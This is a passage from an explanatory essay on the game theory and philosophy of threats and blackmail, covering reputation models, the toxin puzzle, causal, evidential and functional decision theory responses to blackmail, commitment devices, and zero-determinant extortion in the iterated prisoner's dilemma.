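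The store would like to start a price war with the first few rivals to scare off the rest. But in the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the store will share the market if the last rival enters, and that rival therefore enters. The second-to-last rival can see a price war would not change what happens in the last town, so it also enters. The same reasoning works back to the first town. The store therefore shares the market in all 20 towns and gets 40. If it had fought the first three rivals and the other 17 had then stayed out, it would have got 85. Selten accepted the logic, but he wrote that in the store's place he would follow the deterrent strategy.

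In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson (*Reputation and Imperfect Information*) and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*) found that a little doubt is enough to make deterrence work. If rivals think the store might be "tough", meaning that it would fight even in the last town, an ordinary store can gain by behaving like a tough one.

With two towns left, suppose the rivals put the chance that the store is tough at 30%. A rival gains 1 by entering if the store shares and loses 1 if it fights, so it stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is above one half. If an ordinary store never fought, the last rival would conclude from a fight that the store was tough, and would stay out. An ordinary store would therefore want to fight, because it loses 2 by fighting and gains 3 by keeping the last rival out. But if an ordinary store always fought, the last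 rival would still put the chance of toughness at 30% after a fight, and would enter. In equilibrium, an ordinary store fights about 43% of the time, so that after a fight the rivals put the chance of toughness at exactly one half. Since a tough store always fights, the overall chance of a fight is 60%, and the first of the two rivals stays out.

The doubt needed to keep a rival out halves with each extra town left. It is 50% with one town left, 25% with two and 12.5% with three. With all 20 left, a chance of about one in a million is enough to deter the first rival. If the chance is 1%, the first 14 rivals stay out, and deterrence becomes unreliable only in the last six towns.

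This result relies on the strong assumption that all the rivals know what the store did earlier and draw the right conclusion from it. If the store shares even one market, it reveals that it is not tough and cannot deter anyone after that.

### A reputation for refusing

Targets can use the same methods. Schelling points to police officers who carry numbered traffic tickets that nobody can erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer cancel the ticket, so the driver gains nothing by threatening him.

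A target without such a device can build a reputation. Suppose ten racketeers will visit a shopkeeper one after another. Each can demand $1,000 and commit himself to doing $1,500 worth of damage if the shopkeeper refuses. Carrying out the threat would cost the racketeer $500. Like Alice, he gains by threatening only if the chance of payment is above one third, so a chance of refusal above two thirds deters him. The shopkeeper is now in the position of the chain store. If there is some chance that he is someone who never pays, he can gain by acting like one even if he isn't. To deter the first of *n* racketeers, the chance that he is such a person must reach (2/3)ⁿ, or 1.7% when there are ten.

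This works for the shopkeeper because refusing costs him only $500 more than paying, and he saves $1,000 every time a later racketeer leaves him alone. It would not work for Bob, because refusing costs him $9,000 more than paying. He would have to deter nine later threats of the same size to break even, and after the first refusal he would have nothing left to protect. In general, a target whose critical risk is *r* has to deter (1 − *r*)/*r* later threats to break even on each punishment it suffers. A target therefore loses little by building a reputation for refusing when the punishment is only slightly worse than the demand, but if the punishment would be ruinous, a case-by-case target will usually pay however far ahead it looks.

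The racketeers also have to find out whether the shopkeeper paid. If shopkeepers can pay in secret, one who paid can claim that he refused, which makes it harder for one who really did refuse to convince anyone.

### Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

Reputation can make punishing a best reply, because the threatener gains from it later, but it gives no reason to punish when nobody is watching or there will be no later threats. Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) is about the most serious case. A country may be able to prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, but retaliating after an attack would kill millions of people and protect nobody. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. He also thought that a rational and morally good agent who understood this could not form the intention, because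 nobody can sincerely intend to do something they already know they will have conclusive reasons not to do, so such an agent would have to corrupt itself before it could deter the attack.

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) presents the problem without the violence. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The money will be in your account by the morning, and you don't have to drink the toxin to keep it. You know now that you will have no reason to drink when the afternoon comes, so it is hard to see how you could intend at midnight to drink it.

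Alice has the same problem if she has no device. David Gauthier proposed a solution in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), arguing that one should judge the intention and the act together. Suppose Bob is 90% likely to pay, so that sincerely intending to press the button is worth $850 to Alice on average, including the 10% chance that she loses $500. If Bob refuses, that doesn't show her plan was a bad one, so on Gauthier's view it is rational for her to press the button.

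This has some appeal, because the same reasoning explains why it might be rational to keep a promise after the other person has done their part. But it requires Alice to hurt herself and Bob for a benefit she already knows she won't receive. Gauthier later gave up this half of his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that it is rational to go through with a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than you would have expected to be if you had never adopted it. A borrower who repays a useful loan passes this test, since he is still better off than if he had never promised to repay and so never got the money. Alice fails it, because pressing the button would leave her $500 worse off than if she had made no threat.

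The answer may change if the plan is a policy of making many threats. If 80 people have already paid Alice, she can press the button on the last person who refuses and still be far better off than if she had never threatened anyone. It isn't obvious whether the test should apply to the policy or to the single threat. The same question arises for a target who refuses. If Bob refuses Alice and she ruins him, he is $9,000 worse off than if he had been willing to pay. Gauthier's revised test counts against refusing if it is applied to that one threat, but it could count in favour if it is applied to a lifetime in which most threateners left Bob alone because of his policy.

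Derek Parfit denied that an act is rational just because it follows from a disposition that is useful to have. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagines sharing a desert island with a man who has become a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats. The man has a bomb that would destroy the island, and he uses it to make Parfit his slave. Parfit can free himself by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer, since there is then no point in threatening him. Both changes of character are useful to the person who makes them. But if the man makes one more threat anyway, Parfit ignores it and the bomb kills them both. Parfit says that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, but that it is still irrational to ignore a threat when you know that doing so will be disastrous for you and better for nobody.

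Parfit also gives a simpler example, which he calls Schelling's answer to armed robbery. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was sensible, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence sensible.

These examples seem enough to show that an act is not rational merely because it comes from a disposition that was worth having. Someone who holds Gauthier's earlier view can answer that a drug bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas Alice would be carrying out a plan that she still thinks was the best one available. Supporters of LDT answer instead that when a threatener has predicted the target's decision, refusing helps determine whether he makes the threat at all. Parfit's examples don't refute this claim about how the decision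 and the threat are connected, but it is least convincing in a case like his, where the target has visibly become a threat-ignorer and is threatened anyway.

If Parfit is right, a rational threatener needs a device that binds her or a reputation for carrying out threats, because a target who knows she is rational will expect her to back down. If Gauthier's original view is right, a sincere intention is enough. But the target would still have to know that her intention was sincere, and he couldn't tell from her words alone, because a bluffer would say the same thing.

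## Why some targets pay and others refuse

A target can be quite sure that a threatener will carry out her threat and still refuse. Whether it refuses depends partly on what it compares when it receives the threat, and CDT, EDT and LDT differ on what to compare.

### A blackmail letter and three theories

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017) compare the theories using a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, even she can't stop it. She can perfectly predict what the target will do, and she runs the program only if she predicts that the target will pay. The program notifies the target by letter, and the letter has just arrived.

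The program is a commitment device. The blackmailer gains $1,000 if she is paid and loses $1,000,000 if she is not, so by the payoff condition she should start the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure of being paid.

A CDT agent treats the running program as fixed. Paying costs it $1,000 and refusing costs it $1,000,000, so it pays. An EDT agent knows the program is running, and given that, paying is much better news than refusing, so it pays too. Both are case-by-case targets here. The blackmailer can follow their reasoning, so she felt safe starting the program.

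FDT is the member of the LDT family that Yudkowsky and Soares defend. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure responded to such a letter by paying or by refusing. If it paid, the blackmailer would have predicted that and started the program, and the agent would lose $1,000. If it refused, she would have predicted that and left the program alone, and the agent would lose nothing. The agent therefore refuses, and the blackmailer, who can also follow this reasoning, never writes to it.

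An agent that refuses after getting a letter is reasoning about a world in which no letter came, which seems odd. If the predictor is perfect, this never happens, because no refuser gets a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the agent should also refuse when the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose that 0.09% of the time, the predictor wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A policy of paying costs $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900, on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses even when it has the letter and knows both that the predictor has made a mistake and that refusing to pay $1,000 will cost it $1,000,000.

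The agent has not vowed never to pay, however. If she made this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, refusing would be the more expensive policy and the agent would pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which it pays. This looks like a misprint, since refusing would then cost only $110 on average.)

### A letter that threatens nothing

EDT agents have a weakness that CDT agents do not. In a case called XOR blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this.

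| | House has termites | House is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Homeowner who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Despite the name, the predictor threatens nobody, and the letter has no effect on the termites. But once the letter has arrived, paying would prove that the house is sound, and refusing would prove that it isn't. Paying is therefore the better news, so an EDT agent pays. Knowing in advance that it will pay doesn't help it.

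Suppose the chance of termites was 10% before any letter came. A homeowner who would pay loses $100,900 on average, and one who would refuse loses $100,000. An EDT agent choosing a policy before the letter came would refuse, and it would spend up to $900 to stop itself from paying later.

A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot cause the house to be sound. An FDT agent also refuses, because it recognises that its answer affects whether it gets a letter but not whether it has termites. The predictor can therefore get money only from the EDT agent, and she needs no commitment device and does not risk having to carry out a punishment.

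### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

The blackmailer with the program made mistakes only about refusers. A more ordinary blackmailer would also miss some people who would have paid. Suppose the target loses 1 if it pays and 9 if it is blackmailed and refuses. The blackmailer correctly predicts the target's response with probability *a*, whether its policy is to pay or to refuse, and she sends a letter only if she predicts payment.

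A target that would pay gets a letter with probability *a*, so it loses *a* on average. A target that would refuse gets a letter only if she is wrong, so it loses 9(1 − *a*) on average. Refusing is the better policy when

9(1 − *a*) < *a*,

which means that 10*a* has to be more than 9, so *a* has to be above 0.9. If she is right 95% of the time, paying costs 0.95 on average and refusing costs 0.45. If she is right 80% of the time, paying costs 0.8 and refusing costs 1.8.

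More generally, if paying costs *x* and refusing under blackmail costs *y*, refusing is the better policy when *a* is above *y*/(*x* + *y*). The accuracy required rises quickly as the punishment grows compared with the demand:

| Case | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing under blackmail | Refusing is better if accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper and a racketeer | $1,000 | $1,500 | 60% |
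| The example above | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Bob and Alice's button | $1,000 | $10,000 | 90.9% |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |

If the blackmailer mistakes payers for refusers and refusers for payers at different rates, a different form of the rule is easier to use. Refusing is better if refusers get letters less than *x*/*y* times as often as payers do. This fraction is the target's critical risk, so for a target that would give in to even a small chance of punishment, refusing is better only if the blackmailer very rarely mistakes a refuser for a payer.

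Human blackmailers will often be less accurate than this. Alice's threats were profitable because she relied on a visible sign that 80% of payers and only 10% of refusers showed. If she threatens everyone who shows it, a policy of paying costs Bob an average of 0.8 × $1,000, or $800, while a policy of refusing costs him 0.1 × $10,000, or $1,000. He is slightly better off as a payer, even though the sign is much more informative than most first impressions of a stranger.

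People are predictable to some extent. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) mentions an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61% more often than it lost, or about 62 wins for every 38 losses. Whether somebody will pay a blackmailer may be easier to predict than their next move in a game where they are trying to be unpredictable, but 90% accuracy would still be hard to reach.

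A blackmailer's high rate of correct guesses is not enough to make refusing worthwhile either. If nine people in ten would pay, a blackmailer who writes to everybody is right 90% of the time, but refusers get as many letters as payers and gain nothing from their policy. A policy of refusing helps a target only if that same target would have been more likely to get a letter with a policy of paying.

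William MacAskill raises a related difficulty in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In Newcomb's problem, a predictor might rely on something like nationality, because Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. She is not running anything like the target's decision procedure, so FDT seems to treat her forecast as a mere statistical correlation, and an FDT agent would then choose as a CDT agent does. The same difficulty applies to blackmail. An FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who targeted it because of its accent, but refuse one who had thought carefully about how it reasons. There are many cases in between, and it is hard to believe that the right answer switches abruptly at some point between them.

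MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. The two calculators are doing the same calculation if the sign's meaning is reversed there, but different ones if it means what it does here. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that working out what depends on an agent's decision procedure is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

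Other features of human blackmail make refusing more attractive. Human blackmailers can often change their minds. If the blackmailer in this example publishes only half the time when a target refuses, refusing costs 4.5 on average instead of 9, and the accuracy needed falls from 90% to 82%. Blackmailers may also demand more money later. If paying once leads to two further demands that the target also pays, paying costs 3, and the accuracy needed is 75%. With both changes, the accuracy needed is 60%.

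But in some cases blackmail is profitable and paying is still the better policy. Suppose the blackmailer gains 1 from each payment and loses only 0.5 by publishing, half the population would pay, and she correctly predicts whether someone would pay 80% of the time. Four fifths of the people she writes to will then pay, and she earns 0.7 per letter on average. If a target loses 1 by paying and 9 if she publishes, her predictions are too inaccurate to make refusing worthwhile. An FDT agent that considered only its own case would therefore pay her, so being good at decision theory would not make it pointless to threaten.

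An LDT agent may have to consider more than its own case, because its decision determines what every agent using the same procedure does. Suppose such agents make up 80% of the people Alice might threaten, and she can't tell who would pay. If they all refuse, at most 20% of her targets will pay, which is less than the third she needs, so she threatens nobody. If they make up only 10%, their refusal alone will do little to deter her.

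### Doing at least as well as a rock

Yudkowsky has a simpler argument for refusing. In the 2024 discussion of Alexander's essay, he said that a rational agent should always do at least as well for itself as a rock. Behaving like a rock is easy, so an agent that is doing worse than one should just do that. He made an exception for cases where somebody wants to punish a certain way of making decisions and will make themselves worse off to do it.

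Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Yudkowsky added a third move, Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either of them makes it, and assumed that the players are programs that can read each other's code.

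A threatener could write a program that defects if its opponent cooperates and plays Nuke otherwise. A naive program reads this code and looks for its best reply. It gets 0 by cooperating and −100 by doing anything else, so it cooperates, and the threatener gets 5. If the threatener had written a program that always defected, the naive program would have defected too and each would have got 1, so the threat gains the threatener 4.

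Now suppose the opponent is a rock, a program that defects whatever its opponent's code says. The threatening program plays Nuke and gets −100, while a program that defected would get 1. Someone who knows she is facing a rock has no reason to write the threatening program.

Under the payoff condition, the threatener has to be more than 96% sure that her opponent will give in, because she stands to gain 4 and lose 101. The naive program gives up 1 by cooperating and would lose 101 if nuked, so its critical risk is only about 1%. The threat is very risky for the threatener unless she knows what her opponent will do, but she can learn this by reading its code.

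Two rocks defect against each other and get only 1 each. A program could do better by cooperating whenever it can see that its opponent will cooperate in return, and defecting otherwise. It would get 3 against a copy of itself, and a threatener would gain no more by threatening it than by threatening a rock. Yudkowsky's ideal agent likewise responds to trade but not to threats.

This is a good argument for writing a program that ignores threats, provided that threateners check their target before they commit. If the rock meets a threatening program whose author didn't check, it gets −100, whereas the naive program would have got 0. Once an agent has received a threat, behaving like a rock may also come too late to affect what the threatener believed about it.

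### Ruin for the sake of a dollar

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Suppose you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz thinks it is obvious that you should pay. He argues that even if people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose to avoid it.

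He also stipulated that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent could find itself in this position. You are also certain that you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anybody else.

If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent would refuse only if refusers got letters less than a millionth as often as payers. No human blackmailer is likely to predict refusals that reliably, so in real life the agent would probably pay the dollar like anyone else. That makes FDT less alarming as practical advice, but it doesn't answer the objection, because Schwarz can make his imaginary blackmailer as reliable as he likes.

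MacAskill turns the same complaint into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you know for certain what state the world is in and what each option would give you, you should take the option that gives you the most. In his example, you choose between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box because she predicted you would take the right one. If she had predicted you would take the left one, she would have put nothing in it. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did.

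An FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. Its reasoning is the same as in mechanical blackmail, with the $100 in place of the payment and the bomb in place of exposure. People who take the right box almost certainly pay $100, while people who take the left box almost certainly pay nothing. Judged in advance, taking the left box is hardly reckless, since few people would spend $100 to remove a one in a trillion trillion chance of death. But the agent can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks any theory that implies it should take the left box is implausible.

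Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, replied to MacAskill that one should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. He argued that anyone who describes such a case has to say how agents come to be in it, and that it is fair to count all the agents who went through the same process, including those who found no bomb. MacAskill objected that this would make people ignore what they learn, so that someone who used to think they preferred avocado sandwiches would have to keep ordering them after discovering that they liked hummus better. Demski answered that the best policy, judged in advance, is to order whichever sandwich you turn out to like. Judging policies in advance therefore usually gives the same advice as learning from experience. It gives different advice when someone, such as a blackmailer, has acted on a prediction of how you would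 respond to what you learned.

### Who does better, and what that proves

The main reply to Schwarz is that refusers do better because blackmailers usually leave them alone. A reader made this point in a comment on his post. Take 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, with costs of 1 and 9 as before and a blackmailer who is right 95% of the time:

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Letters received | 950 | 50 |
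| Loss per letter | 1 | 9 |
| Total loss | 950 | 450 |

Refusers lose less than half as much as payers overall, although each refuser who gets a letter loses nine times as much as a payer who gets one. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he thinks it is somewhat more adequate to compare how well the theories do in each situation an agent might face, however the agent came to face it. By that test the CDT agent does better, because once it has a letter it always loses 1, while the FDT agent loses 9. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

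Defenders of FDT also argue that you can't be sure you are the real target. If a blackmailer predicts your response by imagining you in detail, she imagines someone who has just received her letter, and if that imaginary person refuses, she never writes to the real one. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

The comparison also depends on the agents' surroundings. *Functional Decision Theory* claims only that its agents do best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do and not on which theory led them to do it. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. As a commenter replied, one can invent such a government for any theory, so the example doesn't count against FDT in particular. Blackmail looks like a fair problem,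 because the blackmailer doesn't care why people pay. But nobody has defined fairness exactly, and Schwarz points out that a supporter of CDT can deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

Even if refusers do better, refusing may not be rational once a blackmail letter has arrived. MacAskill treats what sort of agent to be and what to do as separate questions, and he proposes answering both by looking at causal effects. Being someone who refuses blackmail can have excellent effects, because other people can often tell what sort of person you are, but refusing after the letter has come may have terrible ones. He concludes, as Parfit did, that a rational disposition can lead to an irrational act.

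Schwarz shows how a disposition to refuse could arise without FDT. A CDT agent with strong pride may prefer being ruined along with his blackmailer to giving in. If paying feels like a loss of 10 to him and exposure like a loss of 9, refusing is his best reply even after the blackmail letter arrives, and a blackmailer who knows this won't send one. Schwarz thinks such feelings may explain why evolution has not produced people who give in. His account changes what the agent wants and doesn't say what an agent who cares only about the money should do, but this matters little to a threatener, who only needs to know that the target won't pay.

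The dispute has continued along much the same lines. Levinstein and Soares made the case for FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to make the recommendations of such theories, which people have developed on the online forum LessWrong, easier to accept. It starts from the widely shared view that you should bind yourself to refuse blackmail if you can do so before a near-perfect predictor decides whether to threaten you. It then suggests making one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit yourself to in advance. Someone who had made this commitment would refuse to pay, and would take the box with the bomb, out of loyalty to their past self, while admitting that these were not the rational choices at the time.

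The figures for payers and refusers strongly support being a refuser when blackmailers predict well. Concluding that refusing is also the rational act requires a further premise, that an act should be judged by the policy it belongs to, which Schwarz and MacAskill deny. Schwarz seems right that neither side can establish its view from premises the other accepts. But both sides can criticise a payer who expected accurate blackmailers and could easily have bound himself to refuse, but didn't bother. If he never had a chance to bind himself, only a theory like FDT implies that he was wrong to pay.

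### Binding oneself to refuse

A CDT agent that foresees blackmail has an ordinary causal reason to bind itself to refuse, because a blackmailer who learns that the agent can't pay is less likely to write to it. If the agent loses 1 by paying and 9 by refusing, and the blackmailer will predict its response correctly 95% of the time, binding itself reduces its expected loss from 0.95 to 0.45. It would give up to 0.5 for a suitable device, such as an enforceable contract that takes away its power to pay. If the blackmailer's accuracy were below 90%, the agent would not want the device even for free. So before the blackmailer has made any prediction, the CDT agent uses the same threshold as an FDT agent.

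The FDT agent doesn't need a commitment device, because it will refuse without one. This is why Yudkowsky objects to describing LDT agents as making commitments. He thinks only agents with other theories need commitments, because they can foresee that they will later want to do something they now wish they wouldn't.

A CDT agent that cannot bind itself can lose money even if it fully understands its situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each and lets the buyer take at most one. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must contain money, so a CDT agent will always think that one of them has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. It values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But the box it takes holds money only 25% of the time, so the agent gets back 75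 cents on average and loses 25 cents.

Suppose the seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday, but on Monday she lets the buyer pay 20 cents to cancel the offer. A CDT agent knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so it pays the 20 cents, although it could have kept all its money by turning down both offers. Similarly, a CDT agent that knew it would give in to mechanical blackmail would pay almost $1,000 to keep its name off the blackmailer's list.

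A target also has to bind itself before the blackmailer predicts what it will do. Suppose a blackmailer studied her target last week and will send a letter tomorrow if she concluded that the target would pay. Today somebody offers the target a free device that would make paying impossible. A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change what she concluded last week. If the letter is coming, the agent will lose 9 with the device and 1 without it. If no letter is coming, the device makes no difference. The agent therefore turns the device down, however unlikely it thinks the letter is.

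But a good predictor would have considered whether the target would accept such a device. She would have foreseen that a CDT agent would decline it and pay, while an FDT agent would accept it or refuse to pay even without it. A CDT agent that starts binding itself today can therefore protect itself against future predictions, but it remains a good target for anyone who had already predicted its behavior accurately.

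*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* suggests that for most people it is not too late to make a general commitment to refuse threats, because almost nobody has studied a particular person closely enough to predict whether they would later make one.

A computer program could be in a worse position. If it is deterministic and a blackmailer has a copy of its original code, she can run the copy to find out whether the program would pay, and whether it would first rewrite itself to refuse. If the program follows CDT, it treats the copy as causally separate. It calculates that rewriting itself would not change what the copy does, and would leave it unable to pay if the copy had already shown that it would pay. So it does not rewrite itself. The copy reasons the same way, and the blackmailer learns that the threat will work.

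## Targets that learn by trial and error

The targets discussed so far all understood the threat, whether they gave in or refused. Some agents don't think about the threatener at all. They try different actions and do more of whatever has brought the most reward. Announcing a threat means nothing to such an agent, but someone who can influence its rewards may be able to teach it to give in.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

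Suppose Alice and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma over and over again, with the same payoffs as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy would let one player force an unfair division on the other. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist. Alice can hold her surplus over the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple of Bob's, whatever he does. If *A* and *B* are their average payoffs per round and *m* is the multiple, then

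*A* − 1 = *m*(*B* − 1).

In one strategy that does this with a multiple of 3, Alice looks at the previous round and cooperates with the probability in the last column below.

| Previous round | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Alice's surplus minus 3 × Bob's | Chance that Alice cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only Alice cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
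| Only Bob cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To get these probabilities, count Alice's last move as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected, and add 1/26 of the figure in the fourth column. After mutual cooperation, for example, she cooperates with probability 1 − 4/26, or 11/13. Over a long game these adjustments must average zero, because her rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling for ever. The figures in the fourth column therefore average zero as well, which means that her surplus is three times Bob's. He can change how often each outcome occurs, but he can't change this ratio. Press and Dyson also proved that he can't escape by remembering more of the game than Alice does or by switching strategies rapidly. (They call her strategy "zero-determinant", after a step in their proof.)

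Bob can affect only the size of the two surpluses. If he always defects, Alice soon stops cooperating and both get 1. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. He then averages about 1.91 and she averages about 3.73, which is the most either can get while she plays this strategy. So Bob does better by cooperating, though he would get 3 if Alice always cooperated too.

Alice can demand a higher multiple, but Bob then has less reason to cooperate. With a multiple of 5, she gets 3.94 and he gets 1.59 if he always cooperates. As the multiple grows, her payoff approaches 4.33 and his approaches 1, which he could get by defecting.

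### How the learner comes to give in

Suppose Bob begins by always defecting, makes small changes to his strategy and keeps those that raise his score. At some point he tries cooperating after a round of mutual defection. This lowers his score by 1 in that round, because Alice is still defecting. But she then has a 7/26 chance of cooperating in the next round, and if she does, she keeps cooperating for two rounds on average, even if he has gone back to defecting. He gets 5 instead of 1 in each of those rounds. His average gain is therefore about 2.15, which is more than the 1 he lost, so he learns to cooperate after mutual defection more often.

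Further small improvements lead him towards full cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated this with a multiple of 5 and ten versions of the learner, which differed in how easily each part of the strategy could change. All ten ended up giving the extortioner her maximum score, as did many more learners in other simulations. They did not prove that this always happens, but Press and Dyson thought it likely.

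Alice hasn't announced what she will do, and Bob has to learn it from his own payoffs, so her strategy is not a threat in the strict sense. It still has the other main features of one. She makes Bob's payoff depend on his compliance, and if he holds out she also suffers, getting 1 a round instead of the 3 she could have got by offering fair terms. (Whether withholding cooperation harms Bob or only denies him a benefit depends on the baseline.)

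This means Alice can't bluff. A learner like Bob responds to what has happened to him, so she has to withhold cooperation for as long as he takes to learn. A successful threatener normally doesn't have to carry out the threat, but Alice has to carry hers out to train Bob. Compared with fair cooperation, her payoff is 2 lower in each round of mutual defection and only 0.73 higher in each round of Bob's full compliance. She therefore needs nearly three rounds of compliance to make up for each round of resistance.

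If, however, Bob has what Press and Dyson call a theory of mind, he sees Alice as someone who might change her strategy in response to his. He can then refuse to cooperate in the hope that she will ask for less, and they are in effect playing an ultimatum game. Refusing helps him only if she is paying attention. If she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", she won't respond to his refusal, just as the absent train driver in Schelling's example can't respond to a threat.

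### What makes extortion unprofitable

If Bob is also an extortioner with a multiple of 3, Alice's surplus must be three times his and his must be three times hers. Both surpluses must then be zero, so each player gets 1. Alice does no better against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat keeps their payoffs equal, and her strategy allows equal payoffs only when both are 1.

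Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, turned the problem round by fixing Bob's strategy and letting Alice adjust her multiple. They call a strategy "unbending" if an extortioner who faces it always lowers her own payoff by raising her multiple. In one of their examples, Bob keeps his shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 at twice Alice's:

3 − *B* = 2(3 − *A*).

Combining this with Alice's equation gives the following payoffs:

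| Alice's multiple | Alice's average payoff | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

Alice scores higher than Bob whenever her multiple is above 1, but her own payoff falls as the multiple rises. If she cares about her own payoff rather than beating him, she will reduce the multiple to 1, and both will get 3.

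This policy lowers Bob's score while Alice is still making her demand. Against a multiple of 3 he gets 1.40 a round, when he could get 1.91 by cooperating fully. Like the targets in the blackmail cases, he gains from refusing only if his policy affects what she does. If she no longer adjusts her strategy, he loses about half a point every round with no later gain.

Chen and Fu also modelled the case where both players adjust, but at different speeds. Unbending players who learned quickly could still bring about fair cooperation, as long as they kept some of their resistance.

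Alice's advantage also depends on the payoffs. With the usual ones, she can never do worse than Bob. But she can do worse if a lone cooperator loses so much that the two players together get less when one defects than when both do. In Chen and Fu's example, the lone defector gets 2 and the lone cooperator loses 3, while mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If Bob plays "win-stay, lose-shift" (repeating his last move if it gave him a high payoff and changing it otherwise) and Alice uses a multiple of 3, she averages about −0.52 and he averages about −0.17. Her strategy still fixes the ratio at three to one, but both now get less than they would from mutual defection, so her loss is three times his.

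### People who face an extortioner

People do not learn quite the way Press and Dyson's Bob does. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 students from a first-year biology course in Germany each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The students did not know that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. They got €0.50 for defecting alone, €0.30 for mutual cooperation, €0.10 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating alone, which are the payoffs above at ten cents a point.

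Two of the four programs were extortionate, and the stronger one used a multiple of 3. The other two were generous, meaning they linked the payoffs in a similar way but were not designed to earn more than the student. A student would have earned the most against any of the four by cooperating in every round.

Both extortionate programs earned more than the students who faced them, but less than the generous programs did. The strongly extortionate program averaged 19.2 cents a round, the mildly extortionate one 20.8, the mildly generous one 23.5, and the strongly generous one 23.7. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion didn't cooperate at all, and fewer than 14% cooperated every time.

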